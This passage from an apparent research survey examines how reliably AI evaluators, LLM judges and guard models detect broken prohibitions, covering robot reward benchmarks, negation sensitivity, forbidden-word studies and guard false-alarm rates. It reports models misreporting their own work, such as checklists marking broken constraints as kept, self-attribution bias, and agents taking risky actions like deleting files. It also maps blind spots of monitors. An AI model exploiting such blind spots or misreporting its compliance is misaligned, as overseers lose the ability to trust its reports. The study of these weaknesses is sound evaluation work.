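| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 0.007 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.147 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.112 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.229 |
| TOPReward | 56% | 0.122 |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 0.113 |

The low figures in the first column are encouraging, but they are not miss rates for a usable check. A developer who used the median as the pass mark might reject nearly half of the completed attempts, and a lower pass mark would let more failures through. With only 34 attempts, one attempt changes a figure by about 3 points.

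The two columns also hardly agree. VLAC-Cut is the best of the 26 evaluators in this comparison at detecting falls in the constraint suite, yet it gave half of the failed attempts a score typical of success. GPT-5.6 Terra detected almost no falls there but gave few failures a high final score. An evaluator can avoid scoring failures highly without detecting when they went wrong, if it never raises its score to the level of a success.

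For enforcing a prohibition, judging each moment correctly matters more than judging the final result. In the knife example, the robot corrected its mistake before the end, so a final score based on where the knife ended up would be high. RRM-Bench-1K would not count that high score as an error, because its reference score follows the current state of the task and rises again when the robot corrects a mistake. An evaluator could therefore match all of the benchmark's final scores and still miss every violation that the robot later undid.

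### Missed wrong placements

The true score rises in about 90% of the moments when it changes. This makes overall accuracy misleading, so Liang and colleagues average the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "rising" identifies every rise, and 90.2% of its answers are right, so its F1 is 2 × 0.902 × 1 / 1.902 = 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls. The average is 0.474, which an evaluator that uses the video should easily beat.

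On the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, 19 of 26 evaluators scored below the always-rising program, more than on any other suite. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 21 of the 26 also scored below the program on videos of clean successes, where they reported falls that had not happened. The measure also penalises evaluators that leave their score unchanged from one second to the next.

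The videos contain 54 falls that follow a placement in the wrong destination. The general models caught between 4% and 35% of them when shown two frames at a time, and between 0% and 6% when shown the whole video. A model that reports falls at random will catch some by luck, so each model's catch rate should be compared with how often it reports a fall anywhere. No general model's catch rate was more than 4 percentage points above that baseline. For falls after a robot dropped something or failed to release it properly, the same models' catch rates were 10 to 36 points above it.

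So the general models respond to accidents but barely to wrong placements. A dropped object is a visible setback, but placing a product in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the evaluator checks which basket the instruction named. In one such video, the score Claude Opus 5.5 gave rose to full completion as the robot released the product into the wrong basket. The camera was on the robot's wrist, which may have made the baskets harder to tell apart. Specialised evaluators did somewhat better. Robometer and VLAC-2B exceeded their usual rate by 19 points after wrong placements, but no specialised evaluator caught more than half of them.

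The general models may be more capable than they appeared under these settings. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort and the others at medium. The prompts also asked about progress towards the goal, and a model that misses a wrong placement that way might catch it if asked which basket the product is in. One proposed remedy is to split the check into simple questions like this.

The evaluators responded more clearly to lost achievements. Robometer caught 55% of the falls that followed a lost achievement, and one version of Robo-Dopamine, another specialised evaluator, caught 68%. These falls come from only seven attempts, so a few unusual videos could account for the result.

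Two other findings help explain the errors. In attempts that suffered a setback or ended incomplete, 17 of the 27 evaluators gave scores that usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common test of robot evaluators rewards this because it measures whether scores rise over the course of successful videos, so a program that reads only the time gets a perfect result.

Some specialised evaluators' scores also depend little on the instruction. Liang and colleagues had evaluators score moments when the robot had finished one part of a task but not all of it, first under the full instruction and then under one that asked only for the finished part. The second score should be higher, and it was in 68% to 90% of cases for general models that saw the whole video, but in only 29% to 38% for the Robo-Dopamine models. Such evaluators are a poor choice for enforcing a prohibition,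 because the prohibition appears only in the instruction.

### When the camera cannot see

Hiding the decisive part of the scene lowered the scores of 24 of 26 evaluators. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When the seven general models compared two frames from these videos, six reported progress at 55% to 99% of the moments tested. When the models saw the whole video, the scores they gave stayed nearly flat, which is more sensible.

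None of the 27 evaluators can answer "cannot tell" because of how they take questions and give answers. The two-frame prompt told the models to choose a direction even if the evidence was ambiguous, so the result does not show that they would fail to recognise a blocked view if "cannot tell" were an option.

Assuming that nothing happened out of view is cautious when judging a goal but lenient when judging a prohibition. In one video, a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which does not show the opener going in. If the rule were "do not put the opener in the drawer", an evaluator that assumed this would miss the violation when using the wrist camera.

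More cameras help some evaluators. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, using three synchronised views raised its F1 for falls from 0.348 to 0.514. But the order of the cameras can affect the results. On 18 clips, each of seven specialised evaluators changed its answers more often when a different camera came first than when it ran again on the same input, which is worrying for a rule about left and right.

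### RoboReward's mistaken scores

A second benchmark includes simple mistakes of the same kind. Lee and colleagues had 22 models grade 2,831 robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), then compared their grades with human-checked reference grades. The best model, which the researchers had trained for the job, was off by an average of 0.665 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed to reason about the physical world, was off by 0.906. The general models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

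They describe three of the Google model's errors. In the first, the robot is supposed to pull a drawer out. It fails to grip the handle and collapses beside it, and the drawer stays shut, but the model gives it 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot opens the drawer, but the model gives it only 2. In the third, the robot is supposed to put a toy monkey on top of a towel. The last frame shows it holding the monkey in the air above the towel, and the model again gives it 5.

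The monkey example is the most relevant to prohibitions because "above" and "on" differ only in whether the monkey touches the towel, and a rule such as "do not touch the knife" depends on the same distinction. Three chosen examples can't show how common the error is, but they are consistent with the trouble with depth in *TuringSpace*.

Such mistakes also affect what robots learn. Lee and colleagues trained a robot on the monkey task, and its success rate rose from 5% to 75% when a person gave the rewards, to 50% when the team's own model did, and to 10% when the Google model did.

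The researchers trace part of the weakness to training data, because large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes. They created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the full benchmark.

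The grading scale is unsuitable for prohibitions. An attempt that makes good progress but violates a major requirement gets 3 out of 5. That is reasonable for teaching a robot to improve, but a developer who set the pass mark at 3 would accept attempts that violate major requirements.

### Negation and position together

RRM-Bench-1K is good evidence that evaluators overlook broken constraints, but its constraints come from instructions about what to do. For example, a robot breaks one by using a different basket from the one named. The benchmark does not compare these with negated instructions, so it cannot show whether an evaluator would do better or worse with "do not put the product in the left basket". RoboReward does not test this either, and the studies by Chen and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues test models and robots, not evaluators of behaviour. This evidence therefore leaves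 open whether errors with "not" and errors with position add up or make each other worse.

One sample question from *Humanity's First Exam* combines location and negation. It asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong. They may have misread the negation, missed the steam, misjudged which mugs were at the front or miscounted.

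A proper test would have to tell these causes apart, which takes care even in a simple case. Suppose the rule is "do not put the knife to the left of the plate" and the robot puts the knife down once and leaves it there. The table shows how evaluators with different faults would judge this.

| Where the knife is | Correct verdict | Ignores "not" | Swaps left and right | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
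| Left of the plate | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| Right of the plate | Kept | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Directly behind the plate | Kept | Broken | Kept | Broken |

If the test used only the first two positions, an evaluator that ignored "not" would look the same as one that swapped left and right, and an evaluator with both faults would get a perfect score.

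## Does a model that disobeys prohibitions also fail to notice when they are broken?

A model that breaks a prohibition may still be able to enforce it. Chatbots sometimes use a word right after a user has told them not to, and *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that almost all the models it tested struggled to follow simple rules in 14 text scenarios, even in straightforward cases. Concluding from such failures that models can't enforce rules assumes that they break prohibitions because they misunderstand them, and that checking a rule takes the same ability as following it. Both assumptions are doubtful, although models do often overlook their own violations when they check their work in the same conversation.

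### Forbidding a likely word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) wrote 2,500 prompts that each have one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is ..." or "Spill the ...". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to answer each in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt with the instruction included, 40,000 in all, and used a program to search them for the forbidden word.

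The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often the model used it. If P is the word's probability when nothing forbids it, the chance of a violation is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

The measured rate rose with P, from 5% for words with P below 0.2 to 44% for words with P of at least 0.8, though individual prompts varied widely.

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word. For the most likely words, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt can fail only if the word stays likely. In 40% of all failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out of the top answer. In 27% it raised the probability, compared with 13% of successes, and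 in the rest it changed little. Naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, but this explains only a minority of the failures.

The outcome depends on the last few of the model's 28 layers, where neurons raise the score of the expected but forbidden word and attention heads lower it slightly. In the final layer, for the most likely words, neurons added 12.4 units to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana also replaced the late layers' internal values with those from a run without the instruction. This made the forbidden word more likely in successes and less likely in failures, so these layers carry the instruction's effect, including when it backfires.

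Many of these failures don't look like misunderstanding. The instruction shifted the model's output in the right direction, but not far enough, much as the "not" did in the questions about Madrid and Paris. Some prompts also make the model choose between the rule and the truth. No English word except "Paris" correctly completes "The capital of France is ...", so a model that obeys a ban on "Paris" by answering "Lyon" says something false. Some violations may therefore occur only because the model prioritized the true answer over the rule.

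### Prohibitions in long conversations

Another version of the argument is that models are especially bad at prohibitions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 simulated sessions in which 12 models helped to debug a web application. Early in each session, the model read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three rules, the commission constraints, required it to start every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five, the omission constraints, prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, first person and "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which a program checked by matching strings.

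Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Results for each rule are available for only four models, and the pattern in them is less clear. The table gives compliance at turn 5 and turn 25, averaged over the rules in each group, for sessions where Gamage did not add extra tool descriptions.

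| Model | Three requirements | No bullet points | Other four prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 73% → 20% | 100% → 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 82% → 78% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 97% |
| Nemotron 120B | 46% → 96% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the drop in compliance comes from the rule about bullet points. The main exception is Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks, which fell to 53%. By turn 25, Qwen followed the five prohibitions 79% of the time on average. It met the three requirements only 78% of the time because it usually left out the audit tag.

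Gamage also labelled each rule easy, medium or hard, which helps test whether prohibitions failed more often only because they were harder. For Mistral, a gap remained even among rules labelled hard. At turn 25, the requirement for an incident number held in every report, while the ban on bullet points held in 20%. But the ban on first person, also labelled hard, held in 97%. The design can't show that the type of rule causes the decay, because it has one hard requirement, two hard prohibitions with very different results, and difficulty labels that Gamage assigned.

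Habit is a more likely explanation. Models tend to write long reports with bullet points, but they can easily do without "however". When a model follows a requirement, its earlier responses also give it examples to copy, and so does a bulleted list that has slipped through. Coding tasks show a similar pattern. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Hanzhang Tang, 2026) found that a leading model broke a ban on the Python library urllib in all nine attempts but never broke bans on several other common tools. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found that prohibitions in research proposals were the least often broken of eight types of constraint, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources.

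### Why checking may be easier or harder

A checker reads finished text, so it doesn't have to suppress a likely word. If a report contains bullet points, the right verdict is "broken", and a habit of writing bullet points doesn't make that verdict less likely. Naming the forbidden word sometimes made Rana's model use it, but it helps a checker know what to look for. A checker also needs to find the word only once, while a writer has to avoid it everywhere it would fit. Rana and Gamage both checked for violations with short programs that cannot process negation.

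Simple matching also produces errors. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorted 5,267 apparent violations of a rule against using a certain letter. GPT-5.4 Pro had 431, but in 397 of those it had refused the task and used the letter while explaining why the task was infeasible. Of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 apparent violations, 46 were restatements of the rule. Counts of disobedience can therefore include cases where the model recognised the problem. A good checker has to decide whether such uses count as violations.

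Most rules concern more than a word or a letter, and their violations can be much harder to find. A plan may exceed its budget because of three small purchases described on different pages. An agent may reveal a customer's address by giving the street in one message and the house number in another. The checker has to find these pieces in a long record and combine them. Gamage suspects that long contexts make a model less likely to follow a rule. If so, they could affect a checker too, although a developer can put the rule next to the text it is judging.

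### The same cases for author and checker

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 328 records in which a software agent did something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They made three tests from each record: the model had to judge a short description of the action, judge the full record, and take over as the agent just before the risky step. The table shows how often six of the nine models tested passed each one.

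| Model | Recognises the risk in a description | Spots it in the record | Avoids it when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |

Every model was far better at spotting risks than at avoiding them. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.14 across the nine models, so a model's behaviour as an agent barely predicted its ability as a checker. With only nine models the estimate is rough, but a strong correlation should still have shown up.

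The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Every record was risky, so a model that answered "risky" to everything would have a perfect score for spotting risks. The agents' instructions were also only to complete the task. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for avoiding risks rose from 18.3% to 55.2%, and GPT-4o's from 9.1% to 53.6%.

The researchers had the same model review an abstract description of each proposed action and send back criticism if it found a risk. GPT-4o-mini avoided the risks 26.8% of the time with the guidelines and 71.6% of the time with this reviewer, so a model that often behaved badly could still improve its behaviour by reviewing its own actions. These are old models, and a language model graded their actions.

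In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found an even starker split using logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must choose values that satisfy all of them. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When a tool or user suggested a solution that broke at least one condition, 12 open models adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials. In a separate test that let them work through the same faulty solutions, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution in the first test and rejected every one in the second.

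Here too, a model could get a high rejection rate by rejecting everything. A test on individual conditions that counts both missed violations and false alarms is a better measure. On that test, 11 models scored between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of them did no better than chance. An evaluator that must answer immediately may therefore miss violations that the same model would catch if it could work through the case.

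Kawada and Kellis also found signs of the check's result inside the models. Strengthening that signal changed a Gemma model's answer but had almost no effect on a Llama model's. A model can thus have the information that a proposal breaks a rule and still not use it.

### Overlooking one's own violations

Kruthof's study is the best evidence for the argument from disobedience. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm constraints, while a user pressed them over six turns to make the work more novel or add components. The models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but the share of proposals that departed from a constraint, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these proposals stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it.

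The models also had to end with a checklist of the constraints. The five commercial models departed from a constraint on the checklist 229 times. They marked the constraint as kept in 223 of those cases and flagged none as broken. They didn't flag any of the 4,052 kept constraints either, so the checklists were useless for telling broken constraints from kept ones. A model judge identified the departures and may have been wrong about some, but human raters found violations more often than the judge did.

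Generator-validator consistency is the agreement between a model's answers and its later judgments of them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts with a simple version, in which a model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is correct. By that measure alone, a model that approves everything it writes is perfectly consistent, and Kruthof's models approved nearly everything they wrote.

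These checklists are a poor guide to how the same models would do as separate evaluators. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same actions either after their own turn containing the action or in a new conversation where a user presented it. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, the models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the action was in their own previous turn. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect by itself, so where the action appears in the conversation seems to matter more than who produced it.

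A separate checking stage can still be lenient. In Hanzhang Tang's coding study, a model audited the finished code and disagreed with a rule-based program in 40 cases. The model was too lenient in 29 of them and too strict in 11. The overall effect was small, with compliance at 96.3% by the model's audit and 95.0% by the program's.

### Stating a rule and following it

Models' descriptions of their own rules are also a poor guide to their behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, then compared the answers with their behaviour. The average match was 80% for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama-3.3-70B. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 categories for which the model gave no clear policy. In one mismatch, DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would always refuse requests for religious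 proselytizing, then wrote a post promoting Hinduism. Mittal asked for precise rules, which may have led the models to state overly absolute ones.

The audit doesn't test whether the models would recognise these responses as violations. An evaluator usually has a written policy to apply, so it doesn't need to describe its own habits accurately.

A model can get better at obeying its rules while getting worse at reporting them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to leave out certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing those constraints on request fell from an already very low 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16.

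### What a broken rule reveals about an evaluator

A model's failure to obey a prohibition is only weak evidence that it would miss violations as an evaluator, unless the cause of the failure would also affect its checking. A habit of using bullet points wouldn't stop a model from noticing them in another model's output. Misreading the rule probably would affect its checking. For example, a model that thinks a ban on deleting files doesn't cover overwriting them may overwrite a file as an agent and then approve the same act as an evaluator.

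A developer can check for such misreadings by showing the model its own violations in a new conversation, mixed with work that followed the rule, and letting it reason before each verdict. If it flags the violations but not the compliant work, its disobedience is no reason to reject it as an evaluator of that rule.

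## Does a verdict change when the same rule is worded negatively?

Verdicts sometimes change, though a leading model changed its verdict much less often than cheaper ones. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) gave six low-cost LLM judges the same requirements in affirmative and negative English, and the judges changed their verdicts 12% of the time. Another paper reported that small open models endorse forbidden actions in 77% to 100% of answers when the question contains "not", but a later version of the paper attributes much of that result to how it counted answers.

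Before LLM judges, developers scored generated text mainly by the words and phrases it shared with a reference text. Researchers found that inserting "not" hardly changed these scores, because most of the words still matched. For example, six of the seven words in "The robot did not touch the knife" also appear in "The robot did touch the knife".

### Polarity pairs

A polarity pair asks for a judgment of the same action in two opposite wordings. For example, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model has to agree or disagree with "They should rob the store" in one run and with "They should not rob the store" in another. Agreeing with the first sentence counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing with the second:

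a = d ⊕ n

Here d is 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it disagrees, and n is 1 if the sentence is negated and 0 if it is not. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, so a is 1 when the answer counts as an endorsement. The Negation Sensitivity Index, or NSI, is the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest rates of endorsement:

NSI = max(endorsement rate) − min(endorsement rate)

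Suppose a model answers each version 30 times and agrees with "They should rob the store" 9 times, an endorsement rate of 30%. If it disagrees with "They should not rob the store" 9 times, the rate is again 30% and the NSI is 0. If it ignores the "not", it will agree with the second sentence 9 times and disagree 21 times. Disagreeing with that sentence counts as endorsing the robbery, so the rate is 70% and the NSI is 0.40.

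The NSI can miss a model that ignores negation completely. If such a model agrees with a share *p* of proposals in either wording, its NSI on the pair is |1 − 2p|, which is 0 when *p* is one half. A model is most likely to be evenly split on dilemmas without a clear answer.

The NSI can also penalise a model that reads every word correctly. "They should" and "they should not" are contraries, so a model that considers an action optional can disagree with both without contradicting itself. The formula counts these answers as 0% endorsement in one wording and 100% in the other, which gives an NSI of 1. A model that answers "disagree" both times to avoid taking a side gets the same score.

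### The audit of 16 models

Elkins and Chun (2026) introduced the index in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* and used it on 16 models. They wrote 14 dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. Each dilemma came with four proposals. Two were a simple pair like the robbery pair. The other two added a goal: "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" and "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". They took 30 samples for each combination and collected about 27,000 usable answers.

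The table gives the share of answers that counted as endorsing the action in the first version of the paper.

| Wording | Open models (4) | US commercial models (8) | Chinese commercial models (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do the action | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do the action | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it requires the action | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the action | 100% | 57% | 44% |

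The open models' result on the simple pair is almost exactly what ignoring "not" would produce. They agreed with 24% of the affirmative proposals, so they would have disagreed with 76% of the negated ones. But a habit of disagreeing would produce the same figures, and it fits the last row better. The models agreed with 31% of the affirmative versions there, so ignoring "not" would have led them to disagree with about 69% of the negated versions, but they disagreed with all of them. They may also have reacted to the first half of the sentence, because "They should not save their daughter" is easy to disagree with.

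Individual models varied widely. The first version gives an NSI of 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 0.20 for GPT-5.1, 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.89 for the smallest Llama model. Reasoning seemed to help, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.23 with it and 0.48 without it. The average was about 0.65 for financial dilemmas and about 0.35 for medical ones, but each field had only two dilemmas, so the difference may come from the particular stories.

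The first version also misinterprets some of its results. In one dilemma, a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably contains both terrorists and civilians. The open models' endorsement rate was 100% for both "should fire" and "should not fire", and the paper concludes that they ignored the negation. Under the paper's formula, however, these rates mean that the models agreed with the first sentence and disagreed with the second, which is consistent. If they had ignored the "not", the rates would have been 100% and 0%. The paper also calls the Chinese models' fall from 37% to 21% a move in the correct direction, but the rate should not have changed.

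### What the later version corrects

The later version, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, checks the counts against human readings of the models' answers. The original prompt allowed only "agree" or "disagree", and the model had to choose before writing a one-sentence reason. A model that rejected the robbery, or refused to judge it, might still answer "disagree" to "They should not rob the store", and the formula then counted that answer as support for the robbery.

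This binary measure overcounted endorsements by 38%. Under the negated wording with a goal, 45.6% of the apparent endorsements came with reasoning that opposed or refused the action. In 13% of all human-coded answers, the reason contradicted the decision. When Elkins and Chun counted only genuine endorsements, the rate under negation was between 32% and 36% for open, US and Chinese models alike. The 77% and 100% figures are therefore poor measures of how often the open models actually supported the action.

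The contradictions are still a fault, because a program that reads only the "agree" or "disagree" field would act on the wrong answer, regardless of the reason given next to it. But the cause could be confusion about what "disagree" refers to, which a developer could probably reduce by changing the answer format.

The later version also narrows the claims about which models are affected. The four open models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, so their results can't be generalized to larger open models. Gemini 3 Flash's NSI is now reported as 0.18 instead of 0.00, so no model is perfectly stable. The first version proposed certification levels that would require a person to confirm any prohibition handled by a model with an NSI of 0.50 or more. The later version presents these levels only as possible triggers for a company's own reviews, because nobody has validated the thresholds.

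The most important correction in the later version concerns prohibitions. The first version describes the results as failures to follow instructions such as "do not approve". The later version accepts that the models gave opinions about what other people should do, and that the audit did not test whether models follow operational instructions. The audit also didn't test whether models notice broken rules. Its dilemmas were designed to have no correct answer, but there usually is a correct answer to whether someone broke a rule such as "do not touch the knife".

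One finding directly concerns evaluators, since the LLM judges that classified the models' answers tended to record abstentions as a yes or a no. If an agent replied that it could not decide whether to delete a file, such a judge might record that the agent approved the deletion. The judge could also make a model's position look stable when the model had declined to take one.

### One requirement in two wordings

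Han and Kim's test avoids the problem with "should" by using two sentences with the same meaning. One of their rules says that a counsellor "asks at least one question about the client's situation" before giving any advice. The negated version says that the counsellor does not give any advice without first asking such a question. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same conversation under the two wordings, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

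They wrote 12 requirements like this in Korean and English. The six judges were low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The judges applied the requirements to 60 real support conversations translated into Korean and 144 short constructed ones, and could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

The judges gave different verdicts for the affirmative and negated wordings of the same rule in 12.1% of cases with English rules and 14.1% with Korean rules. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever they differ, so at least 6% to 7% of these verdicts were wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because this comparison misses cases where a judge is wrong on both wordings. But some of the changes may have been between "met" and "not applicable", which would matter little to a developer looking for violations.

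How often verdicts changed varied widely between models. On the constructed conversations with Korean rules, GPT-5.4 nano changed 24.3% of its verdicts between equivalent wordings and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 3.8%. These two figures also include pairs that express an exception in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran with some reasoning for comparison, changed 3.5% of its verdicts between affirmative and negated Korean rules and none between the English ones. Opus is a stronger model and it also reasoned, so either could explain the difference.

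Some of the changes are random. GPT-5.4 nano often gave different answers to identical requests, though the other five judges were much more consistent. In other changes, the judge clearly reversed the rule. In one conversation, the counsellor's last message summarised the discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the requirement for a summary "met" in both English wordings and in affirmative Korean. But given the negative Korean wording, that the counsellor does not finish without summarising, it answered "violated" on the grounds that the counsellor *had* summarised.

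That requirement produced 25 cases in which a judge changed its verdict between the two Korean wordings but not between the two English ones. In 23 of them, the verdict on the negated Korean rule differed from the other three. The reason Claude Haiku gave shows that it had found the right evidence, so a developer who checked only whether the judge had noticed the summary would miss the error.

These results probably overstate the trouble evaluators have with simple prohibitions, because "does not finish without summarising" contains two negations, while "do not touch the knife" contains one. Claude wrote all the rules and the constructed conversations, which may have given Claude models an advantage. No person checked them before the test, so some pairs may not be exactly equivalent.

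Making the judge write a reason before its verdict raised agreement between models from different companies from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rules and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding one example conversation that met the rule and one that violated it also raised agreement on negated rules, from 0.78 to 0.85 in English and from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean.

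### Changing the rule and keeping the content

A judge that never changed its verdict would pass every test of equivalent wordings, so it is also worth reversing the rule and checking that the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose grading criteria come from clinicians. A language model reversed one criterion for each conversation, and the researchers looked over the reversed criteria.

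When the criterion was reversed, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model. It usually answered "violated" to both versions (82.4% of cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama). In a deployed evaluator, this tendency would mainly produce false alarms.

Some of these double violations may be correct. Suppose the original criterion requires a drug's name and the right dose, and the reversed one requires the answer not to mention drugs. An answer with the right drug and the wrong dose violates both. The judge was also poor at the task in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a satisfying answer with a violating one, the verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Its trouble with reversed criteria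 therefore can't be attributed to negation alone. We also can't assume that current judges share it, because this was one small model from 2024.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers. Its accuracy, averaged over the two verdicts, was between 80% and 88% depending on which model had written the answers. Words such as "not" and "fails" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated. The judge may have treated negative wording as a sign of failure, but doctors may also use such words in criteria that are harder to meet.

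Few tests seem to reverse a text guard model's written policy. *LPG* (2026) comes close by taking unsafe examples and deleting only the rules that each one breaks, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so only 36% of the time. It may have relied more on what it learned about harm in training than on the policy it was given. A guard model like this can score well under its usual rules and still fail to apply a developer's changes to them.

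For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores guards on pairs that use the same picture with two policies requiring opposite verdicts. A guard gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are correct. This is a good design for testing prohibitions because a guard that always outputs "unsafe" scores zero.

Edits that preserve a policy's meaning can still change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving the exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the judge ran again on the same policy. The comparison with reruns is essential because GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewording, but also changed 6.8% when the policy stayed the same.

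### Alarming words in harmless requests

Guard models have to recognise that "How do I kill a process?" is a question about computers. The XSTest benchmark tests this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that safe prompts containing alarming words come with unsafe counterparts, so a guard can't do well by reacting to the words alone.

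*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives some of the newest scores. The table shows each guard's false-alarm rate (the share of safe prompts it flagged) and miss rate (the share of unsafe prompts it passed). The paper reports false-alarm rates only for ARBITER and LR-Guard. The other false-alarm rates follow from each guard's published precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe), its miss rate and the number of prompts.

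| Guard model | False alarms | Missed unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| GradSafe | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

ARBITER, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes out the best cases for a prompt being safe and for it being unsafe, then compares them. LR-Guard learns to do the same without writing the text. Explicitly considering a harmless reading is a sensible way to handle alarming words. Both guards keep false positives and false negatives below 5%.

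The false-alarm rate alone is not enough to judge a model. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, but it rejected only 58.57% of the unsafe ones. Its perfect score on safe prompts may be partly due to leniency toward all prompts.

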